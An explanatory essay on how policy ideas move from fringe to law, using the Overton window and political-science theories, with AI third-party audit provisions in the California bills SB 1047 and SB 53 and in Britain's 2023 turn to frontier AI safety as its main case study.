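# How AI policy ideas move from the fringe to enacted law, with third-party verification as the main case

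## What is the Overton window?

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without others dismissing them as extreme. The range changes over the years. Federal law once banned the sale of alcohol across the United States, but hardly any American politician would propose that now. An idea can also start with a handful of advocates and later become law, and the window is a common way of describing that process, in AI policy as in other areas. The term is named after Joseph Overton, who worked at a think tank in Michigan in the 1990s. Journalists now also apply it to subjects outside policy, including hardcore music, men's footwear and the film *Cats*, as an executive of the same think tank noted in The Detroit News (2025).

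### Overton's idea and its later versions

Overton (1960–2003) trained as an electrical engineer and became senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, which campaigns for free markets and limited government. He came up with the window because the Center needed money. His colleague Joseph Lehman recalled in an interview for On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy* that donors understood what they got when they gave to a lawmaker, but found it harder to see what they got from an organisation with no vote in the legislature.

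Overton planned a brochure with a moving part. Lehman showed a reporter how it would have worked for Michigan Capitol Confidential's article *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life*. He placed a piece of plastic over a sheet of yellow legal paper with the numbers 0 to 100 down the side. A hole in the plastic left only 30 to 60 visible. If the numbers are tax rates, a politician can safely back any rate from 30 to 60 percent, but someone who wants 20 percent has to slide the plastic first. Overton called this the "window of political possibilities". His colleagues renamed it the Overton window after he died in an aircraft accident.

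The Center's earliest article on the idea for a general audience came out three years later. In it, Russell (2006), a graduate student and former intern, asks the reader to picture an upright yardstick with the most extreme policies on an issue at either end and every gradation in between. Only the policies along one stretch of it are politically possible. He explains this with public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats politicians as people pursuing their own ends. Politicians want to win re-election or leave their party strong, so they stay within what their voters accept, even when they suspect that a policy outside it would work better. It follows that a think tank should spend less effort pressing lawmakers to back particular bills and more on changing what people believe.

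Overton's favourite illustration was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s, a politician could propose small changes to home-schooling rules but not charter schools, which are publicly funded and independently run. As parents learned about alternatives elsewhere, politicians found they could back charter schools without losing elections. Popular accounts tend to leave out Russell's point that the bottom edge of the window rose along with the top, so that proposing to take the new freedoms away also became risky.

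Lehman turned all this into a training presentation and gave it dozens of times, mostly to think-tank staff. He says the policies on any topic run from less free to more free, and that Overton drew the scale vertically so that nobody would confuse it with left and right. In *The Overton Window*, Lehman (2010) writes that a policy lies inside the window if officeholders *believe* they can support it and survive the next election, though they can be wrong about their voters. The window can slide up or down, widen, or shrink. Lehman (2009) calls politicians who move it "a rare and special case". Social change normally comes first, then political change, then policy, and the policies that last have strong social movements under them. The movement behind Prohibition was too weak to sustain it. The Mackinac Center's explanatory page describes politicians as "more followers than they are leaders".

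Many people know a different version, in which activists demand something outrageous so that a milder demand looks moderate. Lehman told On the Media that this misunderstands the window, which is "not a negotiating technique". In *The myth of the Overton Window*, published on Slow Boring, the writer Matthew Yglesias calls the popular version a mutant of the original and objects, among other things, that it hides the risk of backlash. Overton's own version depends on persuading people that the idea itself is good.

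The conservative commentator Joshua Treviño added the best-known refinement in a 2006 blog post, which the left-wing site Daily Kos reproduced at length as a lesson for its own side. He listed six steps to full legitimacy for an idea: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, policy. He did not define them, but Mises Wire's *Understanding the Overton Window*, a libertarian opinion piece, does. An unthinkable idea is too extreme for public discussion. Activists debate a radical idea, but the mainstream does not. An acceptable idea is entering mainstream discussion, and a sensible one is widely accepted there. A popular idea has broad public support, and one that has become policy is law.

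### Speech, support and enactment

The stages on Treviño's list measure different things. The first four concern what a person can say in public and still be listened to. "Popular" depends on how many people agree, and "policy" depends on a legislature, with its committees, deadlines and vetoes. Treviño's own example shows that an idea can be acceptable without becoming policy. He rated school vouchers "acceptable" in Michigan while granting that they had recently been heavily defeated there. He also told Daily Kos that the method creates political possibilities but does not in itself pass legislation.

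Background checks for all gun buyers are the standard American example of a policy that is well inside the window by any polling test but has not become federal law. Stanford Public Pulse's *Background Checks and Waiting Periods* draws on nine national surveys from 2022 and 2023, in which support for these checks mostly fell between 79 and 92 percent. *Polls consistently show high support for gun background checks* (Sherman, 2022) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2021 to extend checks to private sales, but the Senate never voted on it. The Trace (2022), a news outlet that covers guns, suggested that checking all buyers may be the most popular policy never enacted at the federal level.

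The mismatch can also run the other way. In 2022 Congress allowed the government to negotiate the price of some prescription drugs for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The health-policy organisation KFF surveyed voters around the time officials finished the first round of negotiations. KFF's *Allowing Medicare to Negotiate Drug Prices Remains Broadly Popular Among Voters* reports that 85 percent favoured such negotiation and that most did not know of the law. The case shows that a major law can pass and take effect without most of the public noticing. Because the policy was popular, it does not show that an unpopular law could do the same.

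These two cases are less unusual than they may sound. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated public support for 39 policies in each American state. They found that policy responded strongly to opinion but matched what the majority wanted only about half the time.

A more recent study bears on the fear of losing the next election, which drives Overton's model. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 state laws with how their own districts voted when citizens challenged those laws by referendum. Legislators sided with their district's majority 66 percent of the time. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district's opinion, the legislator voted with ideology 72 percent of the time. If fear of the voters drove these choices, legislators should have followed opinion more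 closely when their districts were competitive or when they could run again. Matsusaka found no reliable evidence of either pattern.

That counts against Russell's account but doesn't refute it. Every law in the sample had provoked a citizen challenge, so 66 percent is probably a low estimate. Every law had also reached a final vote, so the study would miss the window's effect if the window works mainly by stopping politicians from introducing certain bills. Matsusaka prefers the explanation that voters elect people who already roughly share their views. This would also limit the range of policies that politicians support, but because of their convictions rather than the fear Russell describes.

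### Limits of the model

The window has no unit of measurement. Tax rates run in order from 0 to 100 percent, but most policies have no such order, and even with tax rates somebody has to decide where the window's edges lie. In *The Overton Window*, an opinion piece in The Daily Wire, Lehman concedes that the location of the bounds is "a judgment call" and that the term lends "a slight appearance of precision" to what might otherwise seem a guess.

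Researchers who simulate the Overton window have to invent numbers that the concept doesn't supply. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026), a simulation study, uses two versions of the window. The "hard" window has a fixed width *w* centred on zero, and anyone who voices an attitude further than *w*/2 from zero incurs a fixed penalty. The "soft" window stretches from the lowest to the highest attitude that a person remembers others expressing, and has a separate penalty for going beyond it. One outspoken person can therefore widen the soft window for everyone who remembers hearing them, but nobody can widen the hard window by talking. Whether extreme speech moves the window is one of the main disputes about it, and in this simulation the choice of rule largely determines the answer in advance. *POW* (2025), which maps the range of political positions that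 language models will express, also lists standardised measures of the window's edges as future work.

The model also does not specify what causes the window to shift. Lehman writes in The Daily Wire that there is "no single mechanism", and mentions argument, emotion, authority, personal experience and crisis. The examples that the Center's executives give differ greatly in speed. According to the account in The Detroit News, campaigners against drunk driving needed decades, whereas Lehman writes that COVID-19 made closures and travel bans acceptable almost overnight. A theory that fits both cases is little help in predicting which proposal will move next, or when. The reasoning can also become circular. If the only evidence that a policy was inside the window is that politicians backed it, the window cannot explain why they did. Political scientists have built other models that do specify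 causes, including the policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

Overton's model assumes one public and one set of politicians watching it. Laura Marsh argued in The New Republic in 2016 that Republicans and Democrats in the United States each had their own window, and that no national one remained. Technical subjects divide opinion further. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that surveys about AI usually cover the general public, AI experts, or elites such as chief executives, and these groups give different answers. It cites a comparison which found that American voters and AI experts both favour regulation, but that voters think large-scale harms to society are more likely and more serious. Policymakers' views are the least studied, and the paper found only one earlier study of them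 in the United States, a survey of 690 local officials about AI. A rule on AI companies might therefore be acceptable to voters and experts but still look dangerous to a legislator who expects the companies to fight it, and a single window would not show that difference.

### Audits, evaluations and frontier developers

The AI proposal that best shows these difficulties is a legal requirement that someone outside a company check what it does. The requirement usually applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report that advocates such checks, uses the term for companies that train these models from scratch and for those that significantly extend what an existing one can do. Legal definitions vary, so one statute may cover a company that another does not.

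Third-party verification is any check of an AI company's claims, systems or practices by an outside body. An audit is a narrower kind of check, in which the outside body tests the company against a stated standard, which the company may have written itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for audits that are rigorous and based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". An evaluation is narrower still. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report evaluations, uses the word for an assessment run on a model to find out what it can do, how it tends to behave or what risks it poses. Companies run many evaluations themselves, and those are not third-party verification.

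*Audit Cards* also separates a model audit from a governance audit. Suppose a company has promised to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to delay release if the result is bad. A governance auditor checks whether the company ran the test before release, whether the responsible manager saw the result, and whether anyone acted on it. A model auditor puts the dangerous questions to the model and studies the answers. A company with a weak promise could pass the governance audit while selling a dangerous model, and a company with a safe model could fail it because nobody kept records. A legislature that requires governance audits can use the company's own promise as the standard, but if it requires model audits, someone has to decide what result is good enough. Two politicians who both say they favour "AI audits" may therefore support policies at quite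 different points on Overton's scale.

AI is a useful case because several proposals changed status within three years, fast enough to follow bill by bill. Third-party verification was dropped from bills in California and New York in 2025, and Illinois enacted a form of it in 2026. A comparable change took far longer for charter schools in Michigan. The slow evolution of values, which the Mackinac Center regards as the usual cause, can hardly explain a change within about a year. Part of the explanation may be that Illinois is a different state with different legislators.

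## How do political scientists explain an idea becoming law?

Political scientists have several theories of why a legislature takes up an idea in one year rather than another. Four of the best known are multiple streams, punctuated equilibrium, advocacy coalitions and policy diffusion. Scholars developed them by studying older subjects, such as transport and nuclear power, and have only recently applied them to AI.

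### Multiple streams

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, wanted to know why some subjects get serious attention in Washington while others that seem just as pressing get none. In the late 1970s he held 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three processes, which he called streams, that run at the same time and mostly independently.

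In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix, perhaps because of a disaster or a worsening statistic. In the policy stream, specialists propose, criticise and redraft ideas, most of which fail. According to *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, a Global Family Research Project guide for people who evaluate advocacy, an idea is more likely to succeed if it is technically feasible, is reasonably cheap, fits decision-makers' values and is likely to win public approval. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window opens when the three streams line up, and a policy entrepreneur, someone who has put time or money into a particular proposal, uses that moment to join the streams.

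A proposal therefore has to exist before the crisis that makes people want it. Suppose an AI system helps someone carry out a serious attack, and a state senator wants to respond before the session ends in six weeks. If a campaign group already has a bill on outside audits that defines which companies it covers and what an auditor may see, the senator can introduce it that week. If nobody has one, drafting could use up the session, and the senator will probably settle for a hearing. This is why supporters of a proposal often have their solution first and then look for a problem to attach it to.

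Kingdon's account explains why an acceptable policy can wait for decades, which Overton's does not. For years, universal background checks for gun buyers have been a ready proposal for addressing a recognised problem, but the Senate has not been willing to pass them.

If Kingdon is right, the laws that follow a crisis should consist mostly of provisions that are older than the crisis. Evidence against him would be legislatures that regularly invent policies from scratch in the weeks after a disaster, or major laws that pass when neither the problem nor the politics has changed. In practice the theory is hard to refute. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows open but most close before anyone can exploit them, so a crisis fits the theory whether or not it produces a law. A fair test would require naming the problem, the proposal and the political opening before anyone knew the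 outcome, which politicians who announce a window rarely do. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, was using the word more loosely than Kingdon did when he warned in July 2026 that nations had "a narrow window" to shape AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Kingdon set out to explain how subjects reach the agenda, and Howlett, McConnell and Perl (2013) object that later scholars have applied his metaphor well beyond that. A bill on the agenda can still die in committee. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, Signé (2026) separates the question of why some problems get onto the agenda from the question of why governments never adopt some of the policies already there.

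People who expect an AI disaster have nonetheless learned the practical lesson of having a plan ready. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) urges governments to give AI safety institutes formal crisis powers in advance, with defined conditions for using them. But Chatham House thinks a plan is not enough, because whether a crisis leads to effective rules also depends on how people frame the incident, who has legitimate authority to act, and whether the main players' incentives align.

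### Multiple streams in Washington and the Gulf

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Daniel Schiff (2023) used Kingdon's theory to analyze 63 AI policy documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. He recorded the problems, events and proposed solutions in them. Although the documents mentioned ethics often, their concrete recommendations were mostly about research funding, a skilled workforce, access to data and national security. It was acceptable for officials to raise ethical concerns, but they often did so without proposing a solution.

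Kingdon's survival criteria suggest why privacy turned into proposals more readily than some other ethical concerns. Perhaps this was because engineers seemed able to offer technical fixes for privacy. Proposals to reduce inequality might have conflicted with the goal of faster innovation, and so failed the criterion on values. Schiff presents these explanations as preliminary. The study cannot show which proposals would have passed, because it covers strategy documents rather than votes on bills.

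*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) made less use of the theory in studying the national AI strategies of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain and Kuwait. The researchers coded each strategy for the challenges it named (problems), the measures it proposed (policy), and its references to leadership and resources (politics). They concluded that all three streams align strongly in the Emirates, while Oman and Kuwait have problems and policies but too little political drive.

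Albous and colleagues infer that the political drive is weak largely because the strategies lack implementation plans and measurable goals. But the politics stream is supposed to explain weak follow-through, so weak follow-through cannot also be the evidence for weak politics. The problem is clearest in Bahrain, where they infer weak politics from the absence of a comprehensive national strategy, though they also credit all six states with having one. They found no comprehensive AI-specific law anywhere in the region, including the Emirates, where the streams supposedly align best. One could reply that the Gulf governments wanted strategies and got them, but then the explanation is that rulers adopted what they wanted, and the streams only categorize documents. Kingdon based his theory on a system in which presidents, agencies and Congress have to be brought together, and a state run by directive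 from the top may not need a policy window.

### The Schiffs' experiment on state legislators

A policy entrepreneur first has to get a legislator's attention. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested how to do this. With a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed all roughly 7,300 US state legislators, offering information about AI and a place at a webinar that December.

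They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the email. Some legislators got a story, either about growing competition between the United States and China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others got neutral, factual information with a fact sheet. A control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also stressed either economic and technological competition or ethics and social effects.

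Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, counted a legislator as engaged if someone clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. They report that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control email and stories raised it by 34 percent. (Their later summary for a general audience, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), puts the effect of stories at 30 percent.) They conclude that stories work as well as expert information, but not better. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, regardless of party.

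These are relative increases. If 10 percent of the control group had engaged, a 34 percent rise would mean an engagement rate of 13.4 percent. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet legislated on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that the first of those results is awkward for advocates, because the legislatures with the least access to information need it most.

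The random assignment makes this good evidence about attention, but not about votes. Clicking takes almost no effort, an aide may have done it, and a legislator can attend a webinar on AI to argue against regulating it. The emails offered information and an invitation, so nobody had to take a position on a bill that had opponents and costs.

Another experiment comes closer to that. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, Zelizer (2018) randomly gave state legislators research on pending proposals and found that it changed their positions. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had briefed about 75 members of one southern legislature on 16 bills. However, he was working for a caucus inside the legislature and met the members in person, so an outside group sending one email should expect a smaller effect.

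### Punctuated equilibrium

Kingdon's windows open and close quickly, but he says less about the long quiet periods between them. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones address those periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that change little for a long time and then change rapidly.

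A legislature can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so it leaves most of them to specialists: a committee, an agency, the affected industry and some experts. As long as these people agree on what the issue is about, they can deal with complaints through small adjustments. The arrangement breaks down when outsiders start to see the issue differently. News coverage attracts politicians who had ignored the subject, other committees or courts get involved, and this produces more coverage. In the 1950s, for example, a small group of officials, companies and members of Congress controlled American nuclear power policy and presented nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and progress. After critics got people to see it as a danger instead, the group lost control within a few years.

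Researchers have tested this theory against spending data. If governments responded to problems in proportion to their seriousness, yearly changes in spending should roughly follow a bell curve, with plenty of medium-sized changes. That result would have counted heavily against the theory. Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues instead found that American budgets had many tiny changes, few medium ones, and more enormous ones than a bell curve allows. In *The non-linear effect of information on political attention* (2017), Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues looked for the mechanism by comparing news coverage with congressional hearings. An additional news story raised congressional attention more during a "media storm", a sudden surge of coverage of one topic, than at other times.

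This view helps reconcile the Mackinac Center's examples, in which policy on drunk driving took decades to change and COVID-19 closures took almost no time. The same political system produces both speeds, depending on whether an issue has drawn attention beyond its specialists. Public values need not change much, since a new audience that sees the issue differently may be enough. The theory doesn't predict when a change will happen. Budget data can show that large jumps will happen somewhere, but not whether the next one will be in AI audits or farm subsidies.

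### Advocacy coalitions

Paul Sabatier thought a few years was too short a period to understand any policy. He began publishing his theory in the late 1980s and developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. Political scientists who use it follow a subject for a decade or more and look for coalitions of legislators, officials, researchers, journalists and campaigners who share basic beliefs about an issue and coordinate what they do.

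Sabatier arranged those beliefs in layers. General values, such as how much to trust markets, are at the bottom and hardly ever change. Beliefs about the policy area, such as whether companies can be trusted to check themselves, are in the middle. Details, such as how often an auditor should visit, are at the top, and people give these up first. Evidence can therefore change a bill's provisions without bringing the two sides closer together. Major change usually needs a shock that shifts power or resources between coalitions, although opponents sometimes learn from each other or settle because neither side will accept the stalemate any longer.

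The theory would be in doubt if alliances regularly re-formed from one bill to the next, if new evidence often led people to drop their basic beliefs about a policy, or if large policy changes kept occurring while the same coalition stayed in charge and nothing had disturbed it.

Overton sees politicians mostly as followers of public opinion, while Sabatier assumes they hold convictions of their own. Sabatier's view is more consistent with Matsusaka's finding that legislators tend to vote with their ideology when it conflicts with their district's opinion. Coalitions also explain who keeps a proposal alive after a policy window has closed.

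For AI, the evidence is thin so far. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe three camps, using one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance with as little regulation as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. These could be the belief systems of three coalitions, but three texts cannot show that anyone coordinates. Oldenburg and Papyshev also use a different theory and do not measure whether any camp changed a law. Most proposals aimed at frontier developers date from 2023 or later, so they have existed for much less than Sabatier's decade. The sides may not have settled either. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which surveyed 129 state legislators, notes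 that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan.

### Policy diffusion

The theories above mostly explain change within one political system. Diffusion research covers what governments take from each other. In Overton's own example, too, Michigan parents became more favorable to school choice partly by hearing about alternatives elsewhere.

Researchers usually distinguish four ways a policy spreads between governments, and each should produce a different pattern of adoption. Governments that learn from others should wait for a policy's results and adopt it if it worked. Those that copy should follow a prominent or neighbouring government whatever the results. Those that compete should watch their economic rivals, and perhaps hold back a rule that might drive companies to them. When a policy spreads through pressure, the adopters should be governments that depend on a more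 powerful one.

The main rival to diffusion as an explanation is that governments respond independently to the same event. Several governments that regulate AI soon after ChatGPT's release, for example, may be reacting to ChatGPT rather than copying one another. To show diffusion, a researcher needs evidence that a common cause would not produce, such as borrowed wording or an order of adoption that follows the ties between governments.

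The best-known claim about how technology policy diffuses is the Brussels effect, the idea that European Union rules spread because companies find it simplest to follow them everywhere and other governments then adopt similar ones. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, found that the EU AI Act's influence abroad better fits a looser process, in which governments try their own versions and revise them as they learn from each other's experience.

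The Gulf states have adopted general AI principles more readily than binding obligations. Albous and colleagues found that all six states had joined UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on AI ethics and a non-binding UN General Assembly measure, but none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty. The states' strategies share principles such as transparency and fairness with the AI Act, which Albous and colleagues interpret as a sign of the growing influence of global standards. But AI guidelines almost everywhere include such broad principles, so the resemblance is little evidence of who copied whom.

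### Britain's turn to frontier AI in 2023

In March 2023, the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and called specific rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT "premature". Eight months later, the government hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded the first state institute for testing advanced models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) gives the fullest account of what happened in between.

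ChatGPT had come out the previous November. Around the time of the white paper, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, and members of both houses of Parliament argued that the government's plans were already out of date. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The official summary, reproduced in the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, mentions risks including "existential threats". In June Sunak announced the summit. The government had also set up a £100 million taskforce, mainly to build British AI capability. Sunak redirected it towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, to lead it. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute.

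Much of this fits Kingdon's account. In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested holding a global AI summit in London to discuss ethics. In the same report, the committee described talk of superintelligence as out of touch with reality. Five years later, the company heads revived the idea of a summit to address a problem the committee had played down. The taskforce also existed before the government decided that its purpose was safety. Baumgartner and Jones would instead point to the issue's move from regulators and select committees to the prime minister's office.

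Neither reading comes from the people who documented the episode. Ritchie and colleagues write a history and use no theory of policymaking. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had helped propose frontier AI regulation in 2023, so he is describing a debate he took part in. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the government's change of approach to a perceived crisis and a framing of AI as a threat to humanity. This accounts for the direction of the change, but not for why Britain ended up with a summit and an institute instead of a statute.

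ChatGPT also took European legislators by surprise, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, but they were already negotiating the AI Act. According to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* in Tech Policy Press, they revised the bill and added a separate regime for general-purpose models, which became law in 2024. Britain and the EU faced the same shock, and the EU, which already had a bill, produced binding rules. This is about the best support for Kingdon that AI policy offers, though it compares only two cases, which differ in more than the bill. Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and a government with his views might not have acted on a finished draft.

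The Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government had a recognised problem, a public commitment and a parliamentary majority, but it still had not legislated when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. They suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from the United States. If so, competition between governments worked against passing a rule.

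## How did AI audits enter legislation, and why were they struck out before 2026?

Kingdon thought a proposal has to exist before legislators want it. AI audits met that condition early, since researchers had described them in some detail by 2020, four years before a state legislature voted for them. In 2024 and 2025, lawmakers in California and New York wrote audit requirements into three bills. California's governor vetoed one, and legislators removed the requirement from the other two before passing them.

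### Verifiable claims and outside audits

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published principles for ethical AI, but outsiders had little way to tell whether they followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) called on developers to make "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence. For example, a company might state that an outside team spent two weeks trying to extract personal data from a model and failed. Somebody could check that, unlike a general statement that the company takes safety seriously. Brundage and colleagues compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technology behind it rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

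The report had 59 authors, including employees of Google and OpenAI, where Miles Brundage then worked. Its first recommendation was only for a task force to research how to conduct and pay for third-party audits. The auditor might be an independent body backed by government power, a government agency, a private expert organisation, or the company's own staff, who would publish some of their results. The report also described a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the safety outcome it wants and private bodies compete to provide the oversight. This is close to the later proposal for independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to do the checking. Brundage and colleagues wanted private auditing to supplement government regulation, not replace it.

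Two years later, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, complained that lawmakers interested in audits were mostly proposing that companies audit themselves, as in the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act. They thought this overlooked the outside auditors who had made the important discoveries. For years, the US government's standards institute had tested facial recognition products without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. After an outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to the problem, the institute found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

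Raji and colleagues also doubted that bringing in an outside auditor would be enough. A consultant hired by the company may be a third party only in name, depending on the company for payment and permission to publish. A company can also use a good result on one question to distract from a bad result on another. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups while it faced legal action over how it had collected images of people's faces. Raji and colleagues concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold anyone accountable. Their effect would depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, which standard applies, and who reads the report.

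AI audits had two groups of supporters with somewhat different concerns. Raji and colleagues wrote mainly about discrimination in areas such as hiring, policing and housing. Many people who signed the 2020 report worked on the risks of much more capable systems, and the state bills addressed those risks.

### The 2023 survey and the companies' promises

The best support for the claim that experts agree on audits comes from a survey in the spring of 2023. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, think tanks and other organisations to rate 50 practices that leading AI companies might adopt. Of the 51 who replied, 98 percent somewhat or strongly agreed that the companies should commission third-party audits of their models. The average rating was 1.8 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree)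 to 2 (strongly agree), one of the highest in the survey.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Schuett and colleagues chose participants for their expertise in the safety and governance of advanced AI. The sample could not represent AI researchers in general, let alone the legislators who would have to vote for an audit law. Respondents also supported nearly every practice on the list. On average, 85 percent agreed with each one, and fewer than 5 percent of ratings expressed any disagreement.

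The survey asked what companies should do, not what the law should require of them. Respondents were less supportive of companies notifying a government before releasing a model, which averaged 0.9. But support extended beyond the companies' critics. Respondents who worked at AI companies gave higher ratings across the whole list than academics or people from civil society, and Schuett and colleagues took the item on model audits from a company's own published plans.

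The companies soon made promises along these lines. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and to take account of outside evaluations as appropriate. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test major new models before release. These commitments were all voluntary, so no regulator could have fined a company for skipping a test.

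Supporters of legislation cited these promises to argue that a law would add little burden if the companies already did the work. The companies could reply that a law was therefore unnecessary.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first of the three bills. It applied to future models that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The version that reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) that June gave outside auditors a small role. A new state office would set up an "optional" scheme for accrediting them, and developers would use them "as appropriate".

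The committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, made auditing compulsory. From January 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model or using it commercially. The auditor would check whether the developer had met the bill's requirements. One requirement was to write a safety protocol clear enough for a third party to readily tell whether the developer had followed it, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues had meant by a verifiable claim.

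In the same analysis, the committee denied that the bill created a state licensing regime for AI. This was formally correct, because a private auditor would issue the certificate. But a developer that could not get one would have had to keep its model off the market, so the practical effect might have been much the same as being refused a license. The committee gave no separate argument for compulsory audits and described the change in a short paragraph among a dozen others.

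The bill's opponents had written their letters about the earlier text, so they did not discuss the new duty either. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the bill's requirements vague and sometimes technically infeasible, and warned of high compliance costs. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, predicted that the bill would entrench the largest developers.

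Both houses passed SB 1047 with an audit duty in it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the passages of his veto message that the committee later reprinted, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings, and lacked a basis in evidence about where the technology was heading. He also wrote that California must adopt and enforce safety protocols. None of these passages is about auditors, so the veto is poor evidence that Newsom found audits in particular unacceptable.

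### The working group's report

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of academics and policy experts to advise him on regulating the most advanced models. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In their final report, published in June 2025, they called third-party risk assessment "essential" for building evidence about the risks of these models and giving developers an incentive to make them safer.

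The group gave three reasons for preferring outsiders. Thousands of people are willing to look for problems, far more than any company employs for that work. They have more varied backgrounds than the developers, so they notice different things, and they have no commercial ties to the company. The report also argued that independent scrutiny of what energy companies knew about climate change could have helped governments act sooner, and suggested that companies would compete to have better safety practices if outsiders verified them.

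The report endorsed outside scrutiny in general but no particular bill. Outside scrutiny could mean thousands of volunteers probing a model for weaknesses or an accounting firm visiting once a year. These are quite different, and legislators had to decide which, if either, to put into law.

### SB 53 gains an audit duty

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. Large developers would have to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The version of 8 July 2025 required developers to say how they used outside assessors, but did not require them to use any. Even the bill's supporters seem not to have pressed for such a requirement. The Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors, wrote a long letter with allied groups about how SB 53 carried out four of the working group's recommendations, which did not include third-party audits.

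Eight days later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added them, with Wiener's agreement. From January 2030, a large developer would have to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would report on two matters:

- whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, with any instances of substantial noncompliance
- any places where the protocol was too unclear for anyone to tell

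The developer would have to hand over whatever the auditor reasonably needed. The audit team would need at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of AI models. The developer would keep the full report for five years, and the attorney general would get a high-level summary within 30 days. An auditor who broke the rules could be fined up to $10,000, and a developer could be fined up to $10 million for repeated and dangerous violations.

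The committee argued for audits at some length this time. It compared a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam. It also said the state should not wait for a catastrophe before requiring audits.

The new duty was considerably weaker than the one the same committee had written into SB 1047. It would have started two years later and measured developers against their own protocols rather than against the law. A bad report would not have stopped a release. In the terms of *Audit Cards*, SB 53 would have required a governance audit but not a model audit, because nobody would have had to test a model with dangerous questions.

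The clause would also have provided little of what the working group had praised. One auditing firm a year would not have brought in thousands of testers or a wide range of backgrounds. The advantage it was most likely to provide was independence, which it required but did not define. But the developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, an arrangement that Raji and colleagues had warned about.

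### SB 53 loses it again

The committee approved the amended bill by 10 votes to none, but by 5 September the audit duty had been removed. When SB 53 came back a few days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed more than a dozen ways the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", starting with the loss of the audits. The committee noted that the duty had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, but did not explain further.

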